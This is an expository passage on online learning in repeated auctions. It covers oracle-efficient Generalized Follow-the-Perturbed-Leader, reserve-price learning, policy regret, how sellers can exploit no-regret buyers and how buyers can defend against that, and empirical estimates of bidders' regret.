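The bidder can recover part of this gap by recording an item's value on its own instead of its threshold whenever the threshold is higher. An item's supporting value is never above its value alone, so the bidder would have lost the item at either price. The recorded prices therefore give the same payoffs for the algorithm's bids but make every fixed bundle look cheaper, which strengthens the guarantee. How high the rivals bid also no longer matters, because P is now at most the value of the most valuable single item.

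With this change, the traveller's recorded prices are 60 and 100, and the benchmark rises from 0 to 200, which equals the payoff of the best fixed bid. In the six-day example, the benchmark rises to 141, the payoff from bidding on one item alone. The best fixed bids still earn twice as much, because a bid on A wins on the first three days and a bid on B wins on the other three. Finding items where a bid on one wins when a bid on another loses is the part of the problem that encodes set cover.

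If every bidder follows a no-envy algorithm without overbidding, the weaker benchmark still guarantees a constant fraction of the best possible total value.

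## Perturbing with invented data when payoffs are not linear

A small change in a reserve price, the lowest price a seller will accept, can greatly change the seller's revenue. Suppose the only bidder in an auction bids 0.60. The seller earns 0.60 with a reserve of 0.60 and nothing with a reserve of 0.61. Revenue is not linear in the reserve, so the seller can't summarise past auctions in a short cost vector and add noise to it, as the driver does with travel times.

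Drawing separate noise for every choice of reserves is impractical, because with ten bidders and 100 price levels there are 10²⁰ choices. The oracle also could not use this noise, since it takes only a list of past bids and returns the best reserves. Generalized FPL avoids both problems by adding invented bids to the list. It relies on some structure in the payoffs, because an oracle is not much help without it.

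### Why an oracle is not enough

Hazan and Koren prove their lower bound of order √N on the running time by dividing N actions into √N blocks of √N actions each. They pick one action in each block at random to be good. In round t, the good actions in block t and all later blocks have loss 0, and every other action has loss 1. After the round, the learner finds out which action in block t was good.

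For example, suppose there are nine actions in three blocks, and the good ones are 2, 6 and 7.

| Round | Actions that cost 0 | What the learner finds out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 6 and 7 | 2 is good |
| 2 | 6 and 7 | 6 is good |
| 3 | 7 | 7 is good |

Action 7 never has a loss, so the best fixed action has a total loss of 0. After round 1, actions 2, 6 and 7 all have a total loss of 0, and the oracle may return any of them. If it returns 2, the learner has a loss of 1 in round 2. After round 2, the oracle may return 6, which has a loss of 1 in round 3. The oracle can always return an action that the learner already knows about and that will have a loss in the next round.

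To do better, the learner has to search the later blocks by looking up costs one at a time. Finding a good action early enough with probability ½ takes at least √N/4 lookups on average. If each possible bundle of items is an action, that is about 268 million lookups for 60 items and about 280 trillion for 100.

Hazan and Koren's matching algorithm uses the oracle to keep track of the leaders, the actions that have at some point had the lowest total. It runs a version of Hedge on a random sample of roughly √N actions, which very probably includes one of the last √N leaders. After that action has led for the last time, fewer than √N other actions will lead, and a second procedure competes with those. The algorithm cannot detect when this moment arrives, so it uses Hedge again to choose between the two procedures.

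Hazan and Koren extend the lower bound to costs that change gradually over a d-dimensional cube, where achieving low regret can still take time of order 2^(d/2), up to a polynomial factor. The speed of Kalai and Vempala's method therefore depends on costs being linear, and continuity alone is not enough.

### Sharing a few random numbers

Generalized FPL comes from *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design*, which Dudík and colleagues released in 2017 and published in a journal in 2020. Let f(x, y) be the payoff, between 0 and 1, of action x against the opponent's move y. The algorithm uses a matrix Γ with one row for each action and N columns, with entries between 0 and 1. (From here on, N is the number of columns, not the number of actions.) The learner draws a random number αⱼ for each column, uniformly between 0 and 1/η, and plays the action x with the highest value of

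(total payoff of x in past rounds) + Σⱼ αⱼ · Γ(x, j).

All the actions share the same N random numbers but combine them differently. For this to work, the matrix must satisfy two conditions.

The matrix must be admissible, meaning that no two rows are the same. The regret also depends on κ, the largest number of different values in any column, and δ, the smallest gap between two different values in the same column.

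It must also be implementable. For every column j, there has to be a short list of invented opponent moves y with weights w such that, for any two actions x and x′,

Γ(x, j) − Γ(x′, j) = Σ w · (f(x, y) − f(x′, y)), summed over the list.

The learner multiplies the weights in each list by αⱼ, adds the lists to the real history and calls the oracle once. The oracle returns the action with the best noisy total, and the learner never has to write down the matrix. Only differences between actions matter, because adding the same amount to every action's total doesn't change which one is best.

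Hazan and Koren's example has no such short lists. Two good actions from neighbouring blocks differ in cost against only one opponent move, so the lists would have to contain almost all of the √N good actions, and the learner doesn't know which actions are good.

### Why the choice is stable

With a suitable η, the regret of Generalized FPL is of order

N√(Tκ/δ).

As in the proof for ordinary FPL, the regret is at most the payoff lost by not seeing the current round in advance plus the payoff lost to the noise. The first loss is at most the probability that seeing the round would change the learner's choice, which Dudík and colleagues bound one column at a time.

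Suppose column j contains only zeros and ones, and all the random numbers except αⱼ are fixed. Let S₀ be the highest noisy total, leaving out αⱼ, among the actions with a 0 in this column, and S₁ the highest among those with a 1. The learner picks an action with a 1 if αⱼ is greater than S₀ − S₁. One more round raises S₀ and S₁ by between 0 and 1 each, so this cutoff moves by at most 1. The chosen action's entry in column j changes only if αⱼ lies between the old cutoff and the new one, which has probability at most η.

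A column with κ different values has κ − 1 cutoffs, and a round moves each of them by at most 1/δ. The probability that a given column's value changes is therefore at most (κ − 1)η/δ, and the probability that any of the N columns' values changes is at most N(κ − 1)η/δ. If none changes, the action stays the same, because no two actions have the same row.

The noise costs at most N/(2η) on average, since each αⱼ has mean 1/(2η). The regret is therefore at most

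TN(κ − 1)η/δ + N/(2η),

which is N√(2T(κ − 1)/δ) for the best η. (The published proof counts the changes a little differently and gets a larger constant.) If the oracle's answer can fall short of the best total by up to 1/√T, the regret rises by about √T. Against opponents who react, the learner draws new random numbers every round.

### Setting a reserve for each bidder

Suppose a seller auctions one advertising slot per round to n bidders and can set a different reserve for each. The seller removes everyone who bids below their reserve. The highest remaining bidder wins and pays the larger of their own reserve and the next highest remaining bid. For example, if A bids 0.9 with a reserve of 0.6 and B bids 0.5 with a reserve of 0.3, A wins and pays 0.6. If A's reserve were 0.95, B would win and pay 0.3.

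The seller sets each reserve to one of the K levels 1/K, 2/K, …, 1 before seeing the bids. The simplest matrix has one column per bidder, containing that bidder's reserve. A single invented auction implements each column, because if bidder i bids 1 and everyone else bids 0, the revenue is bidder i's reserve. But each column has K different values spaced only 1/K apart. For ten bidders and 100 levels, the regret bound over a million rounds is about 1.4 million, which is more than the largest possible revenue.

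Dudík and colleagues get a much better bound by writing each reserve in binary and giving every bit its own column, which makes κ = 2 and δ = 1. With 100 possible levels, each reserve needs seven bits, so ten bidders need 70 columns, and the bound falls to about 99,000.

The difficulty is to find invented bids whose revenue reproduces a single bit. With three levels, the reserves 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have the codes 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the bidder is alone in every invented auction. The bids for the first bit are

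- 1/3 with weight 3;
- 2/3 with weight 2;
- 1 with weight 4.

A reserve of 1/3 sells in all of these auctions and earns (3 + 2 + 4)/3 = 3. A reserve of 2/3 sells only to the two higher bids and earns (2 + 4) × 2/3 = 4. A reserve of 1 sells only to the highest bid and also earns 4. For the second bit, a bid of 1/3 has weight 6 and a bid of 1 has weight 3.

| Reserve | Code | Revenue from the bids for the first bit | Revenue from the bids for the second bit |
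|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 01 | 3 | 3 |
| 2/3 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

In both cases a reserve earns exactly 1 more if its bit is 1. If the random number for the first bit is 50, the seller multiplies the weights by 50, which gives the two higher reserves an advantage of 50 over the lowest.

Suitable weights exist for any number of levels, and the seller can find them by working down from the highest bid. A bid of h/K adds revenue for a reserve of h/K but not for the next reserve up, so once the higher bids have their weights, one weight for this bid produces the right difference in revenue between the two reserves. If the weight on the highest bid is large enough, none of the others will be negative. The levels must exclude a reserve of 0, because it earns nothing from a lone bidder whatever the weights are.

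If the seller can set any reserve between 0 and 1, restricting the choice to a grid of K levels loses at most 2/K per round, or at most 20,000 over a million rounds with 100 levels. Doubling the number of levels halves this bound and adds only one bit per bidder.

### Half the revenue, or all of it with a hard oracle

Roughgarden and Wang had already given a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem that guarantees at least half the revenue of the best fixed reserves, minus a term that grows more slowly than T. Dudík and colleagues explain that the algorithm replaces the revenue with a simpler function that is always within a factor of two of the true revenue. The task then becomes online linear optimisation, which ordinary FPL can solve.

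Generalized FPL doesn't lose this factor of two, but it needs an oracle for the original problem, and no known polynomial-time algorithm finds the best reserves for every list of past bids. Dudík and colleagues suggest using integer-programming software, which is often fast in practice. In the example with ten bidders, Generalized FPL guarantees more than half the best revenue if the best reserves earn more than about 198,000 over the million rounds, or 0.2 per round.

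The same method works for other choices sellers make. In the table, n is the number of bidders or buyers, and the bounds leave out constants.

| What the seller chooses | Regret bound |
|---|---|
| A reserve for each bidder, with s identical units on sale | ns · log T · √T |
| A price for each of m items | nm · log T · √T |
| The thresholds of a level auction on a grid with K steps | nK² · √T |

When the seller posts a price for each item, each buyer takes the bundle they like best at those prices. The binary code used for reserves also works here, with invented buyers who each want only one item. The bound in the table holds when supply is unlimited and each buyer wants either a single item or one particular bundle.

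In a level auction, each bidder has their own list of thresholds. The bidder who passes the most thresholds wins and pays the lowest bid that would still have won. With enough thresholds, such an auction earns almost as much as Myerson's auction, which has the highest possible expected revenue when bidders' values are independent.

An implementable matrix is easy to find here, because each column is the revenue in one invented auction. In most of these auctions, one bidder bids 1, the last bidder bids some multiple of 1/K, and the rest bid 0. As the last bidder's bid rises, the winner's price jumps from one of their thresholds to the next. The revenues therefore determine all the thresholds, so no two level auctions have the same row. But the matrix is so large that, with ten bidders and K = 100, the regret bound is below the largest possible revenue only after about 17 billion rounds.

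Dudík and colleagues also show that level auctions can compete with Myerson's auction when bidders' values change through occasional random shocks. The regret is then of order n^(1/5) · T^(9/10), or about 400,000 for ten bidders over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

All these results assume that bidders bid their true values, which is reasonable if new bidders arrive each round or if bidders don't think ahead. A repeat bidder could bid low for a while to lower their future reserve. The seller can reduce this risk by setting reserves for groups of similar bidders, so that no single bidder has much influence over their own reserve.

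### Bidding on every item separately

A bidder in simultaneous second-price auctions can use Generalized FPL to compete with the best fixed bid vector, not just the best fixed bundle. Suppose the bidder's values for bundles lie between 0 and 1, bids are multiples of 1/K, and the bidder never overbids. Each column of the matrix then contains the bids on one item.

To implement the column for item j, the bidder invents auctions in which every other item has a threshold of 1, so the bidder can't win any of the others. The threshold for item j takes the values 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on, up to just below the value of item j on its own. Dudík and colleagues weight each invented auction so that a win always contributes 1/K.

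For example, suppose K = 4 and the item alone is worth 3/4.

| Invented threshold | Profit from winning | Weight | Weighted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |

A bid of 1/2 beats the first two thresholds and earns 1/2 in total. A bid of 3/4 beats all three and earns 3/4. The total always equals the bid, as the column requires.

With m items, the regret is of order mK√T. For 30 items, eleven permitted bids on each and a million rounds, the general formula bounds the regret at about 424,000, out of a possible million. The rule against overbidding keeps the bids from adding up to more than 1, so the noise adds at most 1/η to the regret instead of N/(2η), and the bound falls to 2K√(mT), or about 110,000.

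Hedge would have a regret bound of about 3,200, because at most 848 million bid vectors obey the rule. But it would have to update the weights of all those vectors after every auction, while Generalized FPL adds at most 300 invented threshold vectors to the history and calls the oracle once.

This answers a question that Daskalakis and Syrgkanis left open. It doesn't contradict their hardness theorem, because Generalized FPL runs in polynomial time only if each oracle call counts as a single step. The oracle has to find the best bids against a list of threshold vectors, which is the problem that encodes set cover. A bidder can learn efficiently if it has a program that solves this problem quickly for the lists that arise in its market, but Generalized FPL doesn't provide one.

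The lists also get longer, because the oracle needs every past threshold vector, not just a running total for each item. A program that is fast enough for a thousand vectors may be too slow for a million.

### Doing better on easy sequences

Generalized FPL's bound is the same whether the market is stable or adversarial. In *Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning*, Wang and colleagues (2022) look for bounds that depend not on T but on L*, the total loss of the best fixed action. For payoffs between 0 and 1, L* is T minus that action's total payoff.

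Such a bound needs a stronger kind of stability than the learner's choice rarely changing. One more round must also not reduce the probability of any action, even an already unlikely one, by more than a small factor. Wang and colleagues give an example of an admissible matrix for which an action's probability falls to zero in a single round.

A condition called approximability replaces admissibility. For any action and any move by the opponent, a small shift in the random numbers must be able to offset whatever the action loses in that round relative to all the others. If the absolute changes to the random numbers never need to total more than γ, and the random numbers have random signs and exponentially distributed sizes with mean 1/η, then one round changes the probability of choosing any action by a factor of at most e^(γη).

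A binary matrix with distinct rows meets this condition with γ = N. To favour an action, we can raise the random number by 1 in every column where the action has a 1 and lower it by 1 where it has a 0. The action then gains at least 1 relative to every other action, and it can have lost at most 1 in a single round. The matrix for reserves therefore needs no changes, and the regret for a single item is of order N√L*.

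But this is rarely an improvement for sellers, because L* is small only if the best reserves earn close to the maximum in nearly every round. With ten bidders, 100 levels and a million rounds, the constants in Wang and colleagues' theorem give a bound below the earlier 99,000 only if the best reserves earn more than about 0.99 per round.

Approximability is more useful when the opponent has only a few possible moves. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis had an oracle-based method with regret of order d√T for a bidder who knows that the thresholds will always be one of d given vectors. With 20 such vectors and the 848 million bid vectors above, their bound is 20√T and Wang and colleagues' bound is about 4.5√L*, ignoring constants. For level auctions with s thresholds per bidder, a new matrix reduces the factor nK² to nsK.

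Wang and colleagues cite other work from 2022, by Block and colleagues and by Haghtalab and colleagues, that limits the opponent differently. It studies oracle-based learning when each round's data come from a distribution close to uniform, so the opponent can't choose its moves exactly.

In a stable market, where bids are independent draws from one distribution and one set of reserves is clearly the best, the lead changes only a few times, so follow the leader has very low regret. Wang and colleagues' final algorithm starts with follow the leader and switches between it and their version of Generalized FPL, depending on which has the lower estimated regret so far. In the example with ten bidders, its regret is at most 1,361 plus three times the number of lead changes, however many rounds there are. If bids are adversarial, its regret is at most about three times the bound for their version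 of Generalized FPL.

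## What low regret promises one bidder

A low-regret bidder needs no model of its rivals, who may change their bids without warning. Tardos, in *Learning outcome in repeated games*, describes low regret as noticing a strategy that is consistently good. How useful low regret is to the bidder depends on how well the best fixed bid would have done, and on whether the rivals would have bid the same way if the bidder had acted differently.

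### Two rivals and a value of 10

Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder in a daily first-price auction. To ignore bid increments, assume that the bidder wins ties.

In the first example, the highest rival bid alternates between 2 and 6. Bidding 6 every day always wins and earns 4 a day. Bidding 2 every day wins half the time at a profit of 8, which also averages 4, and no other fixed bid does better. A bidder who matched the highest rival bid each day would average 6. A bidder with zero regret can therefore earn 2 a day less than was possible, or 20,000 less over 10,000 days.

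In the second example, a single rival bids 6 on the day after a high bid (anything above 1) and 1 on the day after a low one. If the bidder always bids 6, so does the rival, and the bidder earns 4 a day. No fixed bid earns more against rival bids of 6, so the regret is zero. But if the bidder had always bid 1, the rival would have bid 1 too, and the bidder would have earned 9 a day.

A low-regret algorithm may never learn this. If the rival has bid 1 on a share p of past days, a fixed bid of 1 would have earned 9p a day against those past bids, and a fixed bid of 6 would have earned 4. The low bid looks better only if p is above 4/9, which requires the bidder to have bid low on more than 4/9 of the days. The record therefore comes to favour whichever bid the bidder starts with. A bidder who starts low and one who starts high can both have zero regret, although the first earns more than twice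 as much.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argue that external regret loses much of its meaning when opponents react. In the second example, it compares the bidder with someone who secretly bids 1 while the rival goes on responding to bids of 6, which could never happen. They propose policy regret, which compares the learner with a fixed action as it would have turned out if the learner had really played it from the start:

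policy regret = Σₜ cₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − minₐ Σₜ cₜ(a, …, a).

With policy regret, the cost in round t can depend on all the learner's actions so far. Against an oblivious opponent, policy regret is the same as external regret. In the second example, always bidding 6 has a policy regret of 5 a day.

No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent who reacts only to the learner's first action. If the learner starts with one particular action, it loses 1 in every later round whatever it does. Otherwise it loses 0 in every round. A learner who starts with that action with probability p has an expected policy regret of p(T − 1) over T rounds. With ten actions, the learner must start with at least one of them with probability 1/10 or more. By penalizing that action, the opponent can cause an expected policy regret of about 1,000 over 10,000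 rounds. The external regret is zero, because all actions have the same loss in each round.

Low policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the last m actions. The learner divides the rounds into batches of τ rounds, with τ larger than m, and repeats one action throughout each batch. It then gives the average cost of the batch to an ordinary low-regret algorithm, as if the batch were a single round. After the first m rounds of a batch, the opponent is reacting only to the current action, so the costs are the ones this action would really have had. If the ordinary algorithm has regret of at most R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

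τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

Longer batches reduce the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn. When R(J) is of order √J, the best batch length gives a policy regret of order T^(2/3).

This works only if the bidder ignores some of what it sees. During a batch of 6s, a full-feedback algorithm would use the rival's bids to rate a bid of 1 as worthless. The algorithm should therefore learn only from the payoff of the bid it made, as does EXP3, a version of exponential weights with importance-weighted estimates.

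EXP3's policy regret against the rival in the second example is at most about 1.08 million over a million auctions, with whole-number bids from 0 to 10 and batches of 28. Always bidding 1 would earn 9 million, so the bidder averages at least 7.9 a day, almost twice what it would earn by always bidding 6. But the guarantee takes a long time to become useful, because over 10,000 auctions the same calculation with shorter batches guarantees only about 4 a day.

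Arora and colleagues prove a rate of T^(3/4) for linear costs when the learner sees only its total cost. The rate improves to T^(2/3) if the learner knows m and leaves the first m rounds of each batch out of the average.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low external regret. The implication fails in the repeated prisoner's dilemma that Tardos uses to show the limits of external regret. In each round, two players each get 0 if both cooperate and lose 10 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gains 1 and the other loses 11. Against an opponent who copies the player's previous move, always cooperating earns 0 and always defecting loses 10 in every round after the first, so a player who always cooperates has no policy regret. But this player's external regret over T rounds is T, because defecting would have earned 1 more in each round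 if the opponent had kept cooperating. An algorithm with low external regret has to move towards defection, which is the worse choice against this opponent.

### Benchmarks that allow a few changes

Rivals' bids can also shift for reasons unrelated to the bidder. Suppose the highest rival bid is 2 for 5,000 days and then 6 for another 5,000. The best fixed bid again earns 4 a day, but a bidder who switched once, from 2 to 6, would earn an average of 6 a day. A natural benchmark is therefore the best sequence of bids with at most s changes.

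We can find how much this benchmark adds to the regret bound by treating each such sequence as a single action in Hedge. With eleven possible bids and 10,000 days, the regret bounds are as follows.

| Changes allowed | Regret bound | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 2,640 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 7,160 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 19,900 | 1.99 |

In this example, allowing one change raises the benchmark by 20,000 and the regret bound by only about 1,500. Allowing 100 changes is worthwhile only if they add almost 2 a day to the best fixed bid's payoff. This benchmark doesn't help when rivals alternate daily between 2 and 6, because the best sequence then changes every day.

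A standard shortcut spares the bidder from listing the sequences. The bidder runs exponential weights on the eleven bids and, after each round, spreads a small fraction of the total weight equally over all of them. A bid that has done badly for a long time then keeps enough weight to recover quickly when conditions change. Tardos describes such methods as classical learning with a bit of recency bias. She cites a result by Foster and colleagues in which the learner earns at least a share 1 − ε of the payoff of any sequence with k changes, minus a term of order (k/ε) · ln N for N actions. This term doesn't grow with the number of rounds, but the loss from the missing share ε grows with the total payoff.

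Arora and colleagues' batching method also works with this benchmark. With eleven possible bids and a million rounds, allowing ten changes makes their bound on policy regret about four times as large.

A bidder who suspects a two-day cycle can take the less demanding option of running one copy of Hedge on odd days and another on even days. Over 10,000 days, their combined regret relative to the best pair of bids is at most about 1,550, so the bidder averages at least 5.8 a day against rivals who alternate between 2 and 6. But the bidder has to think of the pattern in advance. Running separate copies is also a simple way to handle an item whose value to the bidder changes from round to round, but a seller can take advantage of a bidder who does this.

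### How a seller exploits a learner

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller who faces a single buyer and can change the auction rules every round. The buyer's value is a new random draw each round, and the buyer runs a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each possible value.

Braverman and colleagues' results are about mean-based learners. An algorithm is γ-mean-based if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff so far is more than γT below another's. It is mean-based if γ can shrink to zero as T grows. They prove that Hedge, EXP3 and FPL are all mean-based. FPL is mean-based because its noise is of order √T, which rarely overturns a lead proportional to T.

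In the main example, the item is worth ¼ to the buyer half the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 the remaining quarter, so its average value is ½. A seller who always charges the same price can earn at most ¼ per round, or 3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

Now suppose the seller accepts only bids of 0 and 1. A bid of 0 loses and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always wins, but the item is free for the first 6,000 rounds and costs 1 after that. For each value, the table shows the total payoff that bidding 1 in every round would have earned by the end of the free rounds, and how long that total stays above zero.

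| Value | Total after the free rounds | Loss per round afterwards | Buyer bids 1 until round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 1,500 | ¾ | 8,000 |
| ½ | 3,000 | ½ | 12,000 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 0 | 12,000 |

(Each copy learns only from rounds with its own value, which reduces the gains and losses in the same proportion.)

In rounds 6,001 to 8,000, the buyer pays 1 every time, whatever the value. In the last 4,000 rounds, the buyer pays 1 about half the time. The seller collects 4,000 in all, a third more than it would at the best fixed price.

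The buyer has no regret. When the value is ½, always bidding 1 and always bidding 0 both earn nothing overall. A buyer with low regret against bid sequences that change once would have stopped paying soon after the free rounds ended. This defeats the schedule in the example but doesn't prove that such a buyer is safe against every other schedule.

With more options, the seller can take almost all of the item's value to the buyer. Under each option, the seller first gives the buyer nothing, then gives the item away, and finally charges 1 for it. Each option's free phase begins later than the one before. By the time the charges have worn down the total on one option, the next has been free for a while, so the buyer switches to it and is still choosing it when its price rises. Braverman and colleagues prove that, over enough rounds, the seller earns at least a share 1 − ε of the item's total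 value to the buyer, for any ε > 0. With ε = 0.1, this takes 59 options.

The seller can use the same schedule for any distribution of values and fixes it before the first round. Drawing fresh noise in each round protects FPL against opponents who react, so it doesn't help against this seller. In *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers*, Cai, Weinberg and colleagues (2023) extend the result to several mean-based buyers competing for the item.

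These schedules work because the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth. In ordinary first-price and second-price auctions, overbidding is never better than bidding the true value, so a buyer can rule it out. Even against such a buyer, the seller can do better than the best fixed price by lowering the reserve over time. Suppose a first-price auction has a reserve of ½ for the first 4,000 rounds and ¼ for the other 8,000. When the value is 1, a bid of ½ earns the buyer ½ per round from the start. A bid of ¼ earns ¾ per round but only from round 4,001, so its total doesn't catch up until round 12,000. The buyer therefore keeps paying ½ at this value until the end, and the seller's total revenue is 3,500.

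A buyer who never overbids can lose much less to this kind of seller. For example, suppose values range from 1 to a million and the probability that the value is at least v is 1/v. The average value is about 14.8, and the best fixed price earns the seller 1 per round. Braverman and colleagues' bound limits the seller to about 3.7 per round in the long run against any low-regret buyer who never overbids, as long as raising a bid never lowers the chance of winning.

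This may be a problem in practice. Braverman and colleagues point out that search engines generally don't publish how they set reserves. An advertiser who is the only bidder for a keyword may therefore face a reserve that depends on its own past bids.

### Defences for the buyer

Braverman and colleagues also construct a low-regret algorithm that this kind of seller can't exploit. The copy for each value can either choose a bid or imitate the copy for a lower value. In the example with free rounds, the copy for ½ could imitate the copy for ¼, which stops buying at round 8,000. The copy for ½ would then keep 2,000 of the 3,000 it had built up.

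A buyer with no regret about imitating lower values is much like a buyer with no reason to understate their value in an auction that asks for it. The buyer's average purchases and payments therefore approximately satisfy the conditions for a truthful auction, where reporting the true value is always optimal. No truthful auction with one buyer earns more than the best fixed price, so the seller can earn at most that revenue plus a term that grows more slowly than T. According to *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, this term is of order T^(3/4).

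That paper shows that any low-regret algorithm can resist a strategic seller if the bidder changes how it uses the algorithm's probabilities and which rewards it gives the algorithm. The bidder would normally use the probabilities to randomise its bid, but here it uses them to set cut-offs on its value. If the algorithm puts 30% on a bid of 0, the bidder bids 0 when its value is in the lowest 30% of its distribution, and higher values get higher bids in the same way. After each round, the bidder works out how its expected payoff would change with a small increase in each probability, and gives the algorithm these derivatives as rewards.

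For example, suppose the buyer's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the only possible bids are 0 and 1, and a bid of 1 always wins. If the buyer bids 0 with probability x, the cut-off is also x, so the buyer bids 1 when the value is above x. The reward for a bid of 0 is the price minus x, and the reward for a bid of 1 is zero.

Suppose the seller again gives the item away for the first half of 10,000 rounds and then charges 1. Ignoring lower-order terms, the seller would earn about 3,470 from a buyer who runs a separate copy of a mean-based algorithm for each value, compared with 2,500 from the best fixed price. The seller earns only about 760 from a buyer who uses Hedge with cut-offs and a learning rate of 0.01. While the item is free, the advantage of bidding 1 grows by only x per round, and x is falling towards zero. The advantage therefore reaches about 385 by the end of the free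 rounds, and about 480 rounds later the buyer is refusing to pay half of the time.

The general theorem is that the seller's expected revenue over T rounds is at most

T × (the expected revenue of Myerson's optimal auction) + (the sum of the bidders' regret bounds).

If all n bidders use Hedge in this way and each has K + 1 possible bids, the last term is of order n√(T log K). Each bidder's own regret is of order √(T log K), which is the best possible rate.

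The proof compares each round's auction with an imaginary truthful auction that gives every combination of values the same chance of winning. The difference in their expected revenue equals the total extra reward the algorithms would have earned in that round by bidding 0 with certainty. Always bidding 0 is one fixed action, so over T rounds these gains can't exceed the algorithms' regret. The imaginary auction can't earn more than Myerson's auction.

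The seller may change the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never lowers the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. But the theorem covers only single-item auctions, and each bidder has to know the distribution of its own values and learn what every possible bid would have won and cost. The cap holds only if every bidder uses the method. Even then, it only prevents the seller from gaining by manipulating the learners, and the seller can still run Myerson's auction, which already favours the seller.

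Kumar and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for a gradient method in first-price auctions. In games in general, a learner needs low swap regret to be safe from manipulation. This stronger condition means that the learner couldn't have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another.

### Measuring regret from records

A bidder can calculate its external regret afterwards if it has recorded its payoffs and knows every threshold, including those for items it lost. When totals can summarise past rounds, one oracle call on these totals gives the benchmark, and the regret is the benchmark minus the bidder's actual payoff.

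For example, suppose a bidder took part in 1,000 rounds of simultaneous auctions for items A, B and C, with average thresholds of 4.2, 3.1 and 5.5. Any one item is worth 6 to the bidder, any two are worth 10 and all three are worth 12. With these averages as prices, the demand oracle returns B alone, with a profit of 2.9 per round, so the best fixed bundle would have earned 2,900. If the bidder earned 2,500, its regret against that bundle is 400.

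The layered graph makes an audit just as easy for several identical units, but when the items differ, an audit against the best fixed bids may require solving a set cover problem.

The bidder can also divide the record into months and call the oracle once for each. If the monthly benchmarks add up to much more than the benchmark for the whole year, the market has shifted, and low regret over the year is weak evidence that the bidder did well. The bidder can't measure its policy regret from the same records, because they contain only the rivals' responses to the bids it made. To learn how the rivals would respond to other bids, it has to try those bids for long enough to see the reaction.

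Researchers and auction sites often see the bids but not the bidders' values. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, solve this problem by finding every combination of value and regret that is consistent with the data. Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for 200. A higher fixed bid would have got 150 clicks for 300, and a lower one would have got 60 clicks for 90. If a click is worth v, then the advertiser's regret is at least

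- 50v − 100, compared with the higher bid;
- 110 − 40v, compared with the lower bid.

The first is zero or less only if v is at most 2, and the second only if v is at least 2.75, so no value is consistent with zero regret. The smallest possible regret is about 16.7, when v is about 2.33. Each alternative bid adds one linear constraint, so the set of consistent combinations of value and regret is convex and easy to compute. An analyst who picks the value with the smallest regret may underestimate the advertiser's true regret.

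### How much regret bidders have

Nekipelov and colleagues applied this method to data from Microsoft's auctions for search advertising. They estimate that advertisers typically bid well below their values, commonly by as much as 40%. In each advertiser's account, some listings (combinations of an ad and a keyword) had almost no regret. A large fraction had regret well above zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the advertisers were still learning how to bid on those listings.

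Braverman and colleagues cite this study as evidence that bidding on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is largely consistent with no-regret learning. That reading is generous, since no-regret learning fits only some of the listings. Still, in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) found that models of learning bidders predicted bids on Bing about as well as leading machine-learning methods for time series when conditions were stable, and significantly better when conditions changed between the training and test periods.

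In a laboratory, researchers can assign each bidder's value and measure regret directly. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) analyses an experiment in which 120 people bid for advertising positions in groups of five. Each group took part in 1,500 auctions, one per second for 25 minutes, and players could change their bids at any time. A click was worth between 21 and 45 coins, depending on the player.

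Half the groups used the generalised second-price rule, under which each winner pays the next-highest bid per click. The others used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, which makes it optimal to bid one's true value. Within each half, some groups were told their values and others had to infer them from their payoffs.

Regret fell as players gained experience. Over the last 750 auctions, players' total payoffs were 10–20% below those of their best fixed bids, depending on the auction rule and on whether they knew their values. Losses varied much more between players. Those with the highest value lost less than 6% and those with the lowest value lost more than 50%, though they had less to lose in absolute terms. The experimenters assigned the values at random, so differences in skill can't explain the pattern. Nisan and Noti suggest that low-value players overbid out of frustration at repeatedly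 getting the worst positions.

Nisan and Noti also tested how well they could recover the assigned values by choosing, for each player, the value that gave the lowest regret. This method was at least as accurate as standard methods that assume the players are in equilibrium, but all the methods had large errors for low-value players.

The 60 players who bid under the generalised second-price rule could in principle have beaten their best fixed bid by changing bids at the right moments, but none did.

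## What happens when every bidder learns

A low-regret guarantee holds whatever the rivals do, so it also holds when the rivals run low-regret algorithms. If every bidder has such a guarantee, the auction achieves a fixed share of the best possible total value. Prices are harder to predict, because they depend on the auction format and on which algorithms the bidders use. When bidders have budgets, they may not all be able to have low regret at the same time.

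### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Suppose we record every bid in T rounds and then pick one round at random. If a bidder's regret is R(T), its expected payoff in that round is at most R(T)/T below what any one fixed bid would have earned against the same rival bids. When all bidders have low regret, this gap shrinks to zero for each of them as T grows. A distribution of joint play with no gap is a coarse correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching to one fixed action in advance. Low-regret play therefore approaches the set of these equilibria, though it may keep moving within the set.

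In a Nash equilibrium, the players must also choose independently of one another. Learners react to a shared history, which can correlate their actions even if they never communicate. For example, suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors always make the same choice, and use all three equally often. Every round is a draw, and any fixed choice would also have broken even, so neither player has any regret. Yet their choices are perfectly correlated, so this is not a Nash equilibrium.

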